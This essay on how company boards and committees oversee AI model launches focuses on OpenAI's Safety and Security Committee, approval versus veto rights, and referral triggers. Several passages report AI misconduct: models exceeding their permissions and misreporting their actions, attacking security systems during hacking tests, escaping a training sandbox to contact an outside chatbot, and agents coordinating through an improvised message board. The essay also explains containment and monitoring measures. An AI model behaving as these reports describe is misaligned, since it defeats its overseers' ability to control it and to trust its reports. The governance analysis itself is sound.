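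The broadest argument for openness is that publishing reduces the power companies gain from secrecy. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the concern that individual companies have unchecked control over a transformative technology and decide for everyone which risks are acceptable, while competition pushes them to be reckless. A company that keeps its best models to itself and publishes nothing about them may become far more powerful than the governments and citizens who are supposed to restrain it.

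*Democratising AI* points out an awkward feature of this argument. Emad Mostaque, who then led Stability AI, defended the open release of the company's models as a way of spreading control over AI, but did not address who should make such a momentous decision. Stability AI made it alone, so people who thought the release too dangerous had no say, and their objections made no difference once the weights were out.

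### The unilateralist's curse

The same problem arises whenever any one of several parties can do something that affects everybody. The most optimistic party decides for all of them, and in a large group that party is likely to be too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this pattern. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so because he thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting, and they became the country's most reviled pests.

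Suppose that five labs hold the same harmful finding. Each wants to publish only if publication would do more good than harm, and each has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly judging the finding safe. A single lab keeps it secret with probability 0.9. If the labs judge independently, all five keep it secret with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

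1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

If five labs make the same discovery, and each independently makes the correct decision to withhold it nine times out of ten, at least one will still release it about four times in ten, even if none is greedy or careless. For *N* labs that each err with probability *p*, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which rises towards certainty as more labs make the discovery.

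If every lab adds a second review that catches half of its mistakes, each lab's error rate falls to 0.05 and the chance of publication falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If only one lab adds the review, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁴, or about 38 per cent. That lab has halved its own risk of causing the harm, but the world is only slightly safer, because the other four are as likely to publish as before. A board that wants to prevent the harm, and not merely avoid blame for it, has good reason to press other labs to adopt the same review.

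These figures depend on the labs making their mistakes independently. But their staff read the same papers and share many assumptions. They may also ask similar AI models for advice, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that organisations with the same AI adviser will tend to overlook the same things. In the extreme case, all five labs are right or wrong together, and the chance of publication is only 10 per cent.

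Separate reviews only slightly reduce the risk of a mistaken publication when all five labs make the same mistake. All five then want to publish, and the finding stays secret only if every review catches the mistake. If each review has an independent one-in-two chance of catching it, all five do so one time in 32, and the overall risk falls from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent. A single review that could bind all five labs would cut the risk to 5 per cent. A joint decision is therefore more valuable when labs share mistakes, provided that the people making the decision do not share them too.

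Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies. The labs could compare their reasoning, although discussing a dangerous finding may itself spread it. A lab that cannot consult the others can demand stronger evidence before it acts. If it suspects that several labs have the same finding and have not published it, it should treat their silence as a sign that it may be mistaken, although the others may have kept quiet for commercial reasons or not noticed what they had.

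The labs could also agree to let one party decide. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed that even letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the loss in their model. This works because one person is as likely to err towards caution as towards boldness, whereas the boldest of five people nearly always errs towards boldness. Bostrom and his co-authors preferred deferring to existing laws and institutions, an attitude they summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

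All this assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Competition can make matters worse, even among people who worry about safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper about the race to build AI with general human-level ability, models a developer that believes it is safer than its rival. The more dangerous this developer thinks the technology is, the stronger its reason to build it first.

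*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a serious objection to using the curse as an argument for caution. It observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting, and it defends unilateral action as usually beneficial. The model offers some support for this view. If five labs hold a *good* finding and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly suppressing it, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000. Independent decisions make it more likely that a dangerous finding is released, but they also prevent a single overcautious lab from suppressing a useful one. Whether the curse is a problem overall depends on how many of the findings are harmful, and how harmful they are.

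A second review has drawbacks for the same reason. Imagine a lab with 100 papers, five of them harmful, whose managers misjudge a tenth of the good papers and a tenth of the harmful ones. Without a second review, they would publish about 86 good papers and, on average, half a harmful one. A second review that catches half of the remaining harmful papers and wrongly blocks a tenth of the good ones would stop a quarter of a harmful paper on average and block about nine good ones, or about 34 good papers for each harmful one. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful paper explained how to start an epidemic, but not if it explained how to write more convincing spam. The lab would do much better to reserve the review for subjects where harmful papers are common or the damage could be enormous.

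Adding reviewers can reverse the curse, so that good papers are blocked. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the curse applies equally when any one member of a group can prevent something, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. If a good paper needs the consent of five people, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly objecting, the probability that at least one of them blocks it is again 41 per cent.

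## Advice, notice, approval and veto

Each of the five people in the last example could block a paper by refusing consent. Few of the bodies that oversee AI companies have that much power. Some can only advise management, and others can stop a launch if they hear about it in time.

An overseer might be a board of directors, one of its committees or an outside panel. The table lists six powers it could hold, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what happens to a planned launch under each if the overseer does nothing.

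| Power | What the overseer may do | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Give an opinion that management may ignore | The launch goes ahead |
| To be notified | Learn what management plans to do, or has done | The launch goes ahead |
| To demand information | Make staff hand over test results and answer questions | The launch goes ahead |
| To delay | Postpone the launch for a fixed time, or until management meets a condition | The launch goes ahead on the planned day |
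| To approve beforehand | Give or refuse the consent that a launch requires | The launch waits |
| To halt afterwards | Overrule management's decision to launch, or withdraw a model that people already use | The launch goes ahead and the model stays in use |

A company can combine these powers, and a stronger power is often useless without a weaker one. For example, directors who can veto a launch but have no right to advance notice will probably learn about it too late to stop it.

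The strength of a power to delay depends on who decides when the delay ends. A committee that can postpone a launch by two weeks gains time for another test. If the launch has to wait until the committee is satisfied, the committee can postpone it indefinitely.

Halting comes last in the table because it overrides a decision that management has already made. An overseer has to halt an open-weight model before its release, because halting is no use once people have downloaded the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to allow more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark's explanation: "This one can't be deprecated".

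### What silence means

People often call the power to halt a launch a veto, but an approval right also lets the overseer keep a model off the market. The two differ when the overseer is silent, because the launch can then go ahead under a veto but not under an approval right.

Suppose a company plans to open a new model to its API customers on a Tuesday. On the Friday before, staff send a long test report to the board's four-member safety committee. Two members skim it over the weekend and a third is travelling. The chair reads it properly and emails a question about one odd result. By Tuesday, nobody has answered because everyone is busy with the launch, and the committee has not met.

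Suppose a model is due to go on sale on Tuesday and the committee chair's question about it is still unanswered. If the committee has a veto, the sale goes ahead, and by the time the committee meets on Thursday, customers have started building the model into their products. Halting the release would break those products, so the directors need a stronger reason to act than they would have needed on Monday. If the committee's approval is required instead, the model can't go on sale until the committee agrees, which gives the launch team a strong reason to answer the chair's question.

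Directors with a veto must notice the problem, arrange a meeting and agree on what to do before the launch. If the launch instead needs their approval, management must arrange the meeting and persuade them, even though the directors know the same things and have the same doubts in both cases.

The rule also matters when the committee meets but cannot agree. If it needs three of its four members to act and two want more tests, the model launches under a veto, because those two are one vote short of blocking it, but waits under an approval right, because management is one vote short of approval. An absent member in effect votes for the launch under a veto and against it under an approval right.

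Schuett and colleagues warned that an ethics board may be unable to adopt decisions if it needs too large a majority or quorum (the number of members who must take part), which biases it towards inaction. This warning applies to a board with a veto, because a model can be released unless the board acts. But if release requires the board's approval, inaction prevents it, so a demanding quorum makes the board stricter.

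Approval rights delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and directors who must sign off on dozens of routine updates may begin to sign without reading. The overseer also has to be able to meet quickly. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, normally needs eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person but only two days for a remote one. If a panel met every three months and every launch needed its consent, some models would wait for most of a quarter, and management would soon look for ways to avoid the panel.

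A contract might get around an approval requirement by counting the overseer's silence as consent after a deadline, such as five working days. The company could still call this an approval right, but it could release the model if the committee failed to meet. The strength of an approval right therefore depends partly on whether the contract has such a clause.

### Bodies that could only advise

In 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was supposed to meet four times a year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Google employees petitioned for the removal of two members, and a third, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. The council lasted only a week, so nobody found out whether Google would have taken its advice.

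Axon's ethics board is a better test of an advisory board because it lasted three years. Its eleven members held two official meetings a year and spoke to the company in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The board published two annual reports before nine members resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

Axon never asked its advisers about the plan, so it did not have to overrule them. Even a right to advance notice would have let the board object privately before the company publicly committed itself. The members' resignations drew attention to the plan, but members can protest this way only once. By the end of the year, Axon had a new advisory council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

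Schuett and colleagues suggest that advisers can put pressure on a company by publishing their advice, in the hope of a public outcry, or by threatening to resign. Employees may also threaten to leave, which is serious for a company that struggles to hire. These tactics work better on a company that cares about its reputation, and they work only if the advisers know what the company is planning.

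Meta's Oversight Board has real power over a narrow subject, since its rulings on individual posts bind the company. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other AI ethics board that could make binding decisions. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. This separation makes it possible to bind Meta by contract. The board still cannot physically make Meta obey, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring a ruling would be liability for breach of contract.

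Meta's Oversight Board has no binding power over product launches. Meta probably accepts the board's rulings on content more readily because restoring a deleted post costs it almost nothing. Delaying a model by a month could cost a company a lot of revenue and let a rival get ahead. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to oppose any ethics board with binding powers, and binding powers over launches would presumably meet even more resistance.

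A company that wanted to give an overseer such powers by contract would need a separate legal entity to contract with. OpenAI already has one, the nonprofit that controls it.

### OpenAI's committee from 2023 to 2025

On 18 December 2023, a month after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave the board an explicit role in model launches. Management would decide whether to release a model, but the board would have the "right to reverse decisions", according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board could hold back a model even if management had judged it safe.

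OpenAI's 2023 safety plan gave the board a veto, so a launch would go ahead unless the directors objected. This added no legal power, because a board can already overrule its chief executive. It did give the directors better information, because a new advisory group would review safety reports and send them to both the executives and the board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The rule also made it easier for directors to object to one model without starting another fight over who should run the company.

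In May 2024 OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its role was advisory, since it made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It had nine members at first. Four were directors, namely Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive. The other five were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment, so six of the nine worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and new director, joined in June.

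These employees knew the company's procedures best, so it made sense to have them on a committee trying to improve those procedures. But they were badly placed to oppose a launch that the chief executive wanted, especially with the chief executive in the room.

After the review, OpenAI changed the committee's members and powers. In September 2024 Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman and the employees were no longer on the committee. Management would now brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and it would get regular reports on current and future models and on how OpenAI was monitoring models after release. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update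 on our safety & security practices* (2024).

The committee was also to approve a new safety framework with criteria for successful launches. If management applied the criteria faithfully, the committee could influence every launch without voting on each one.

By then the committee had reviewed one launch, that of the model o1. It looked at the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1 was fit for release and at the results of the safety tests. OpenAI described this as a review and did not mention an approval, so the committee's work may not have affected the launch date.

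The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not require the committee's consent. Management could approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". Six months later, OpenAI made California a commitment that sounds much stronger.

### The agreement with California

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which would make it easier to raise money. The nonprofit that controlled the business was a charity with assets in California, so the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervised it and could have opposed the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out OpenAI's commitments and Bonta's promise not to object, which holds only if OpenAI gave him accurate and complete information. Delaware's attorney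 general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in all.

Several of the commitments concern who sits on the two boards and what the directors may take into account. Others protect the nonprofit's control. The company needs the nonprofit's "prior written approval" for six kinds of corporate action. The six include selling its main assets and changing its stated mission, but not launching a model. This is an ordinary approval right, so the company may not act if the nonprofit does not reply.

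Clauses 9 and 11 cover launches. Clause 9 places the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and preserves the authority it received in September 2024, which includes reviewing safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", over the company's actions relating to safety and security "as described above".

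Each of those phrases can be read in more than one way. An "effective" approval right could be a full approval right that works well, or something that merely has the effect of one, such as a veto that management never tests. The lawyers used plainer words for the six corporate actions, so they may have chosen different ones here for a reason. "As described above" refers to processes and practices. On a narrow reading, the committee must approve the company's procedures for testing and releasing models, but not necessarily each model. On a broad reading, it must also approve individual launches, and perhaps decisions about how to train and test models before launch.

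The contract might contain the answers to these questions, but OpenAI has not published it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could only presume that OpenAI was complying with clause 9, because the company had disclosed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force. OpenAI has also not explained publicly what it counts as a matter of "safety and security".

Clause 11 is clearer. It confirms that the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

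Those last words matter because OpenAI's safety framework covers only a few kinds of danger. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A new chatbot that seemed likely to worsen the delusions of a few hundred mentally ill users would cross none of the framework's thresholds. Clause 11 lets the committee stop such a launch even if the model has passed every test the policy required.

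Kolter appears to understand the committee's job this broadly. In an interview a few days after the agreement, he said its work covered the whole range of safety and security issues, not only threats to human existence (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). One example he gave was the effect of AI models on people's mental health.

Clause 11 alone would give the committee only a veto, since the committee would have to decide to halt a release. The "effective approval right" in clause 9 determines whether a launch must wait until the committee has decided. "Halting the release" may or may not include withdrawing a model that customers already use. The power to require measures against a risk might cover withdrawal, or at least new restrictions on a model that OpenAI still runs on its own computers.

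The attorney general's powers are mostly at the weak end of the scale. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control of the company. It must also promptly send the committee's contract and give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. None of this requires OpenAI to give notice of a launch, so the state may not find out if the committee never uses its powers, though it should find out if OpenAI takes them away.

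O'Brien also spoke to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, who later worked on Not For Private Gain's 2026 assessment. Calvin was cautiously optimistic. He thought some of the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, but they might also have little to do with what the company did.

### Two formal delays

In that interview, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or demand changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders had no evidence at the time of whether it had done either.

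Kolter had to say more in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

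Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects launches, and a witness would be unlikely to invent a number as low as two to impress a court. But Kolter is a director of an organisation that was defending itself in the case, and it suited OpenAI to have an active safety committee.

The informal delays are better evidence of the committee's powers than the formal ones. If the committee had only a veto, management could have launched a model while the directors were still waiting for an answer. Kolter's account suggests that management waited for the committee to finish its review, as it would have to under an approval right. This fits the claim in clause 9 that such a right was already "current practice", and Kolter's statement to O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, OpenAI's practice was stricter than its written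 framework, in which the committee only oversees decisions that management has made. But management may instead have waited out of courtesy, in which case it might not wait when a competitor is about to launch.

The word "requested" is also slightly odd, because a committee whose consent is necessary can withhold it until satisfied and doesn't need to request a delay. Perhaps Kolter was only being polite, but his phrase would also fit a committee that asks for delays and relies on management to agree.

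Nobody has said publicly which two models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A three-day delay to repeat a test would mean much less than a three-month one to rebuild a safeguard. It is also unclear how many models the committee reviewed in the 20 months between its reform and Kolter's testimony, so the two formal delays could be a large or small share of its reviews.

A committee may issue few formal refusals because it is deferential. Its part-time members may rarely hear of a reason to object, or may not want to fight over a launch. Refusals may also be rare because management deals with problems before they lead to one. Staff who expect hard questions about a safeguard have a good reason to fix it before they submit the model, so a committee that everyone takes seriously might never need to refuse a launch.

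The informal delays are slight evidence for the second explanation, because a completely passive committee would not ask for more data. But a committee can ask many questions and still accept every answer, so the delays are not conclusive.

It would help to know whether the committee has ever held back a model that both management and the Safety Advisory Group considered ready. If its two formal requests merely repeated what OpenAI's safety staff had recommended, the committee added some weight to their view but did not provide an independent check. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee's judgement, or that the committee has asked only for delays that cost the company little.

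OpenAI's announced delays do not establish which two Kolter counted. Altman himself announced the postponement of the open-weight model in July 2025, which may or may not be one of them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after Kolter's testimony, so that delay cannot be one of the two. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes that decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

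Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model. The agreement with California requires the company to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and the group proposed that the first one include this information. Kolter's concern about confidentiality is a fair reason to leave out the details of a dangerous ability, but a weaker reason to withhold the dates on which management submitted each model and the committee agreed to its release.

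People who worked at OpenAI have also sought the committee's help with matters other than launches. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, appealed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that they said had "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Among other things, they wanted the company to stop pursuing developments that make it harder to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

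The committee's power to grant that request depends on the unpublished contract. If its approval right covers the way OpenAI develops models, it could refuse consent to a harmful design at the start. If the right covers only releases, the committee could block the model's release but could not stop OpenAI from building it, spending heavily on it and using it internally.

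## Which decisions are sent to the board

A committee cannot influence a decision it never hears about, even if it has the strongest approval right. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety and Security Committee as overseeing major model releases. Whoever decides which releases are major controls much of what the directors see.

A company can limit this discretion with triggers, which are events that oblige management to send a decision to the board. Triggers include a model's test result passing a set level, the planned action appearing on a list, staff disagreeing about the action, or a director asking to see it.

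### Test results and lists

A capability threshold directs the board's attention to the models most able to do harm, but how well it works depends on how the company treats doubtful results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached Critical, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

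A trigger that required proof would have fired 25 days later than one that required only serious doubt. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework supports the earlier date. It explains that OpenAI had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and that a single round of testing shows only the minimum a model can do.

Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

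The staff who choose the tests therefore strongly influence what reaches the board. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nobody disputes that separate leaders handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, so a board that relies on thresholds depends heavily on one executive's department.

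Thresholds miss any danger that the company cannot yet measure. OpenAI is in the early stages of working out how to assess whether a model could manipulate the public, and expects to deal with much of that risk by monitoring models after release. The committee may halt a model below every threshold, but no test result will prompt it to do so.

Thresholds are also harder to use once a company's models have passed the top one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, shared a Critical rating for cybersecurity by November 2026. If the board reviews only the first model to reach a level, later ones get no board review, but if it reviews every model above that level, soon every new model will need review.

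A list of actions avoids these difficulties because the company doesn't have to measure danger to know that it is about to launch a new model, offer a new form of access or release weights. Releasing weights belongs on any such list because the company cannot reverse it. Lists also send some harmless launches to the board, and they can lead to arguments about labels, because a product manager who wants to avoid a committee meeting has a reason to call a new model an update.

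Lists also miss dangerous actions that nobody thought to include. Several of the decisions that preceded the attack on Hugging Face did not concern a release, so a list that covered only launches would not have sent them to the board. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed such evaluations three days later.

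Directors cannot order every emergency stop themselves, because some must happen before a committee of part-time directors could meet. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

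Restarting a training run is usually less urgent than stopping one, so a board could let any senior safety employee stop a run at once but keep for itself the decision to resume after a serious breach. OpenAI faced such a decision in August, when it restarted a large training run that it had paused after the Hugging Face attack. In its account, OpenAI described the new safety requirements but did not say who approved the restart.

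### Disagreements and directors' questions

Disagreement among staff can alert a board to dangers that no one listed in advance. The clearest case for referral is when management overrules its own safety experts. OpenAI's board could require that every rejection of the Safety Advisory Group's advice go to its safety committee before launch. Such cases should be rare and easy to identify, and they are where a second opinion from outside management is most useful.

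A rule that sends disputes to the board fails when everybody makes the same mistake. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on unrelated tasks were exchanging messages through an improvised message board. Nobody understood how serious this was, so there was no dispute to send to the directors.

It also fails if people are afraid to object. A member of the Safety Advisory Group who hopes management will renew their one-year appointment may prefer to raise doubts quietly. A board that hears of no disagreements can't tell whether staff agree or are afraid to speak up.

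Even open disputes may not reach the board. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. That may be sensible for minor incidents, but the group works for management, and the company most wants to avoid embarrassment when an incident is serious.

Directors can ask about any subject, including those that the other triggers miss. Kolter testified that requests for data had delayed some OpenAI models, which suggests that such questions can have practical effects. But he was describing questions asked before the committee's final review, when the directors already knew about the model. Directors are unlikely to ask about an experiment that nobody has mentioned to them.

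Random checks would partly solve this. Suppose management handles 100 launches in a year without involving the board, and ten of them should have been sent to the board. If the directors choose ten of the 100 at random and examine them closely, they have about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. They could then correct the rule that allowed the mistake. The checks work only if management keeps a complete list of launches.

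Each director should also have the right to make a request alone. If a request needs a majority vote, a worried director has to persuade colleagues that there is a problem before seeing the evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had expected to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex from October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This was OpenAI's most prominent decision to withhold a model that year, and it did not depend on a new capability.

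Jain explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One concerned whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other how it reported its actions.

These failures are especially worrying in a model that works for long periods without supervision. For example, a user might ask it to repair one program, and it might also change the settings of another. If it doesn't report the second change, the user may not discover the problem until something breaks.

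The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a high standard. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking exercises would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as its developers intended.

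OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards good enough for release despite the model's Critical rating, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct. A trigger based only on capability could therefore have sent GPT-6 Astra to the directors but missed GPT-6.1 Astra. A board that wants to catch such cases also needs thresholds for behaviour, such as a rule that it must hear about any model that behaves worse than the one it replaces.

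If the list of decisions that go to the board had included new models, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would have gone there, unless someone had classed a ".1" version as an update. A rule that refers decisions to the board when management overrules its experts would not have applied, because management reached the cautious decision itself.

There is no public evidence that directors took part. Jain spoke for the company, and NPR had attributed the delay to researchers' concerns. The Safety and Security Committee may have received a briefing or pressed for more tests, but management could equally have made the decision alone. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes give up a planned launch, but it doesn't show what the board would do if they refused.

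Directors still have reason to examine a model that management has shelved. The company keeps the weights and may want its own staff to use them, or it may train the model further and try again. Before a launch like OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a committee could ask whether the new model had passed the two evaluations its predecessor failed, and whether staff had changed the model or only the tests.

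### The release review of November 2026

OpenAI described a broader review process on 18 November. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before the company offers the model to outsiders. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has teams of strong models try to break out. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

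Internal deployment removes much of that containment. Employees can use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI called this a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞.

Before allowing internal use of a model, OpenAI staff test whether it tries to get round safety restrictions and whether monitors can detect harmful behaviour. They also replay records of past Codex work to see how the model tends to act. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called this alignment evaluation "blocking", so a model that fails should not reach employees' ordinary work.

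Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and re-examines the alerts that monitors raised while staff used the model. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. Internal deployment is therefore partly a trial for the public launch. It may reveal problems that short tests miss, but it exposes the company's own systems to the model first.

The board's role in this process seems much the same as in the older policy. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Compulsory reviews make it harder for a model to advance unnoticed, but oversight does not mean that a model needs the directors' consent to advance. A board that wanted one firm rule could require its approval before internal deployment, since a model with access to the company's source code can do serious damage before any customer has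 used it.

### Who signs off at each company

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, management gives final approval, with oversight from a board committee. The framework also applies to models the company has no plans to release. If a model in development reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must put safeguards in place "irrespective of deployment plans".

Anthropic's policy gives directors and trustees a vote when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Whether they vote depends on management's argument rather than on what the model can do or how the company will offer it. Singling out this argument makes sense because a company could use it to justify almost anything a careless rival had already done. But management writes the case, so it can avoid the vote by arguing that the model is safe enough on its own.

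At Google DeepMind, Launch Review approves releases, but the council that includes Alphabet directors is not known to do so. The September 2025 version of the lab's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework left release approval to a leadership team. The policy also applied before release, because Meta committed to stop developing any model that crossed its critical risk threshold. Like OpenAI's older policy, it relied on executives to apply the rule to their own projects.

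### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its newer Frontier Governance Framework cover many of the same subjects. Not For Private Gain called the newer one a "watered-down version" of the other.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, chemical to nuclear weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
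| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models that get round oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Most dangerous models | Safeguards required during development | No deployment until OpenAI has reduced the risk to an acceptable level |

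The critics are right that the newer document contains weaker promises about internal deployment, outside testing and development. They also complain that it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. These differences matter more because OpenAI can be penalised under Californian law for breaking the newer framework, so the company may be more willing to abandon promises that appear only in the older one.

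In other ways, however, the document is broader than the older policy. It covers more kinds of danger and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. A model that helped someone kill 60 people would meet that threshold but fall well below the older policy's.

When OpenAI published the newer framework, four months before this criticism, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. On this view, the newer document is a legal minimum and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

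OpenAI's handling of Astra gives that claim some support. In August the company delayed parts of the model's development because of the older policy's Critical threshold, as the critics acknowledged. But they pointed out that OpenAI had promised to update the policy before any model reached that threshold, and had not done so. It had to work out Astra's safeguards while developing the model.

The newer framework also assigns oversight for European purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union. Management must present material changes to the rules to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the framework does not require the directors to agree before the changes take effect.

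### When an API model gains fine-tuning

Suppose a company releases a model through its API in March. The model solves 41 of 100 hacking problems, and under company policy any model that solves at least 60 goes to a board committee. In September the product team wants to let customers fine-tune the model on their own examples.

The threshold works only if someone tests what customers could turn the model into. Staff who apply it mechanically will reuse the score of 41, because the company's own copy of the model has not changed, and the feature will launch without going to the committee. If they instead fine-tune a copy on hacking exercises, as a malicious customer might, and it solves 63 problems, the decision goes to the directors.

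OpenAI's newer framework partly addresses this problem by committing the company to update its safety report on certain models if their "capabilities materially change through further post-training", meaning training after the main training run. It is unclear from the wording whether training by customers counts, and OpenAI does not have to send an updated report to the board.

A list that includes "new forms of access" might also fail to send the decision to the committee, because the product team can reasonably argue that customers already have access through the API and are only getting another feature. If the list instead includes "any feature that lets customers alter a model", the decision goes to the committee regardless of the test results.

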